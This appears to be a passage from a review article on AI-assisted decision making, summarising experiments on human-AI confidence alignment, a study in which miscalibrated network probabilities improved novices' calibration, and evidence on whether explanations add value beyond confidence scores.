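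The first evidence from people was indirect. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 lay participants on the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues had used. The advice and the participants' confidence were best aligned on the city photographs, the only task where people with advice discriminated better than the advice alone. Alignment was worst on incomes, where the AUC was 0.80 for both the advice alone and the people who used it. The four tasks can differ in many other ways, and the researchers urged caution.

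In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then ran an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's probability of red and could change their guess. The experiment used no trained network. The researchers built the piles so that the AI's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, and changed the alignment by choosing which cards the players saw. In the least aligned group, players tended to see too many black cards when the pile's share of red cards was higher than the AI's probability of red, and too many red cards when it was lower.

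Among players whose first guess was the worse choice, those in the better-aligned groups ended with the better choice at least 15 percentage points more often. This difference may overstate the effect of alignment, because the selection of cards also changed how misleading the players' own evidence was. A fourth group saw the same cards as the least aligned group but received multicalibrated probabilities. In this cleaner comparison, the improvement was only about 2 points. For players who had started with the worse choice, the evidence for any improvement was weak.

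*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds that alignment makes it easier to learn a good policy from experience, because a learner who can rely on alignment has far fewer policies to consider. With three levels of human confidence and eight of AI confidence, there are about 16.8 million ways to decide when to act, but only 165 of them follow the rule that higher confidence never changes a decision from acting to not acting. Data from two human studies suggest that assuming perfect alignment can help even when the real alignment is weaker.

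### What people learn about their own confidence

People may also use a model's confidence to judge how sure they should be. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) tested this with 300 novices, who estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They first practised with feedback, then with a real convolutional network that was right 94% of the time, and finally worked alone.

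One group saw the network's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were usually close to 0 or 1, and a third saw only the network's answers. In the final test, only the first group's calibration had improved. The calibration part of its Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups' scores on that part hardly changed. All three groups became slightly more accurate, by similar amounts.

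The novices were right only about 70% of the time, so they needed to be much less certain than a network that is right 94% of the time. The cautious probabilities seem to have taught them to be less certain in general, with little evidence that they learned which cells were hard. The result concerns people's judgments after they stop using the AI, so it is no reason for a hospital to show doctors miscalibrated probabilities while they decide on treatment.

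### Whether confidence and explanations can replace each other

Explanations were a poor substitute for confidence figures when people had to decide whether to follow a model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found that showing people the model's confidence changed when they relied on the model, but found no such effect for Shapley values. Bansal and colleagues, whose larger study is stronger evidence, found no benefit from adding explanations to confidence. One possible reason is that people could judge the study's beer reviews without highlights, so the explanations gave them little new information.

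These experiments mostly measured whether people answered individual questions correctly, so they don't show that confidence can replace an explanation. None of them tested whether people could discover that a model had learned something dangerous, like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, or contest a lender's refusal, and confidence would not be enough for either task.

We also learn little about experts from these experiments, since the larger ones recruited crowd workers or novices. Kompa and colleagues predict that well-calibrated uncertainty will earn doctors' trust over time, but they don't present this as an experimental result. To better test whether explanations add anything to calibrated confidence, researchers could give radiologists a network that relies on a hospital's markers. All the radiologists would see its calibrated confidence, and half would also see which parts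 of each scan had influenced the network. The researchers would then ask them whether the network was safe to use at another hospital.
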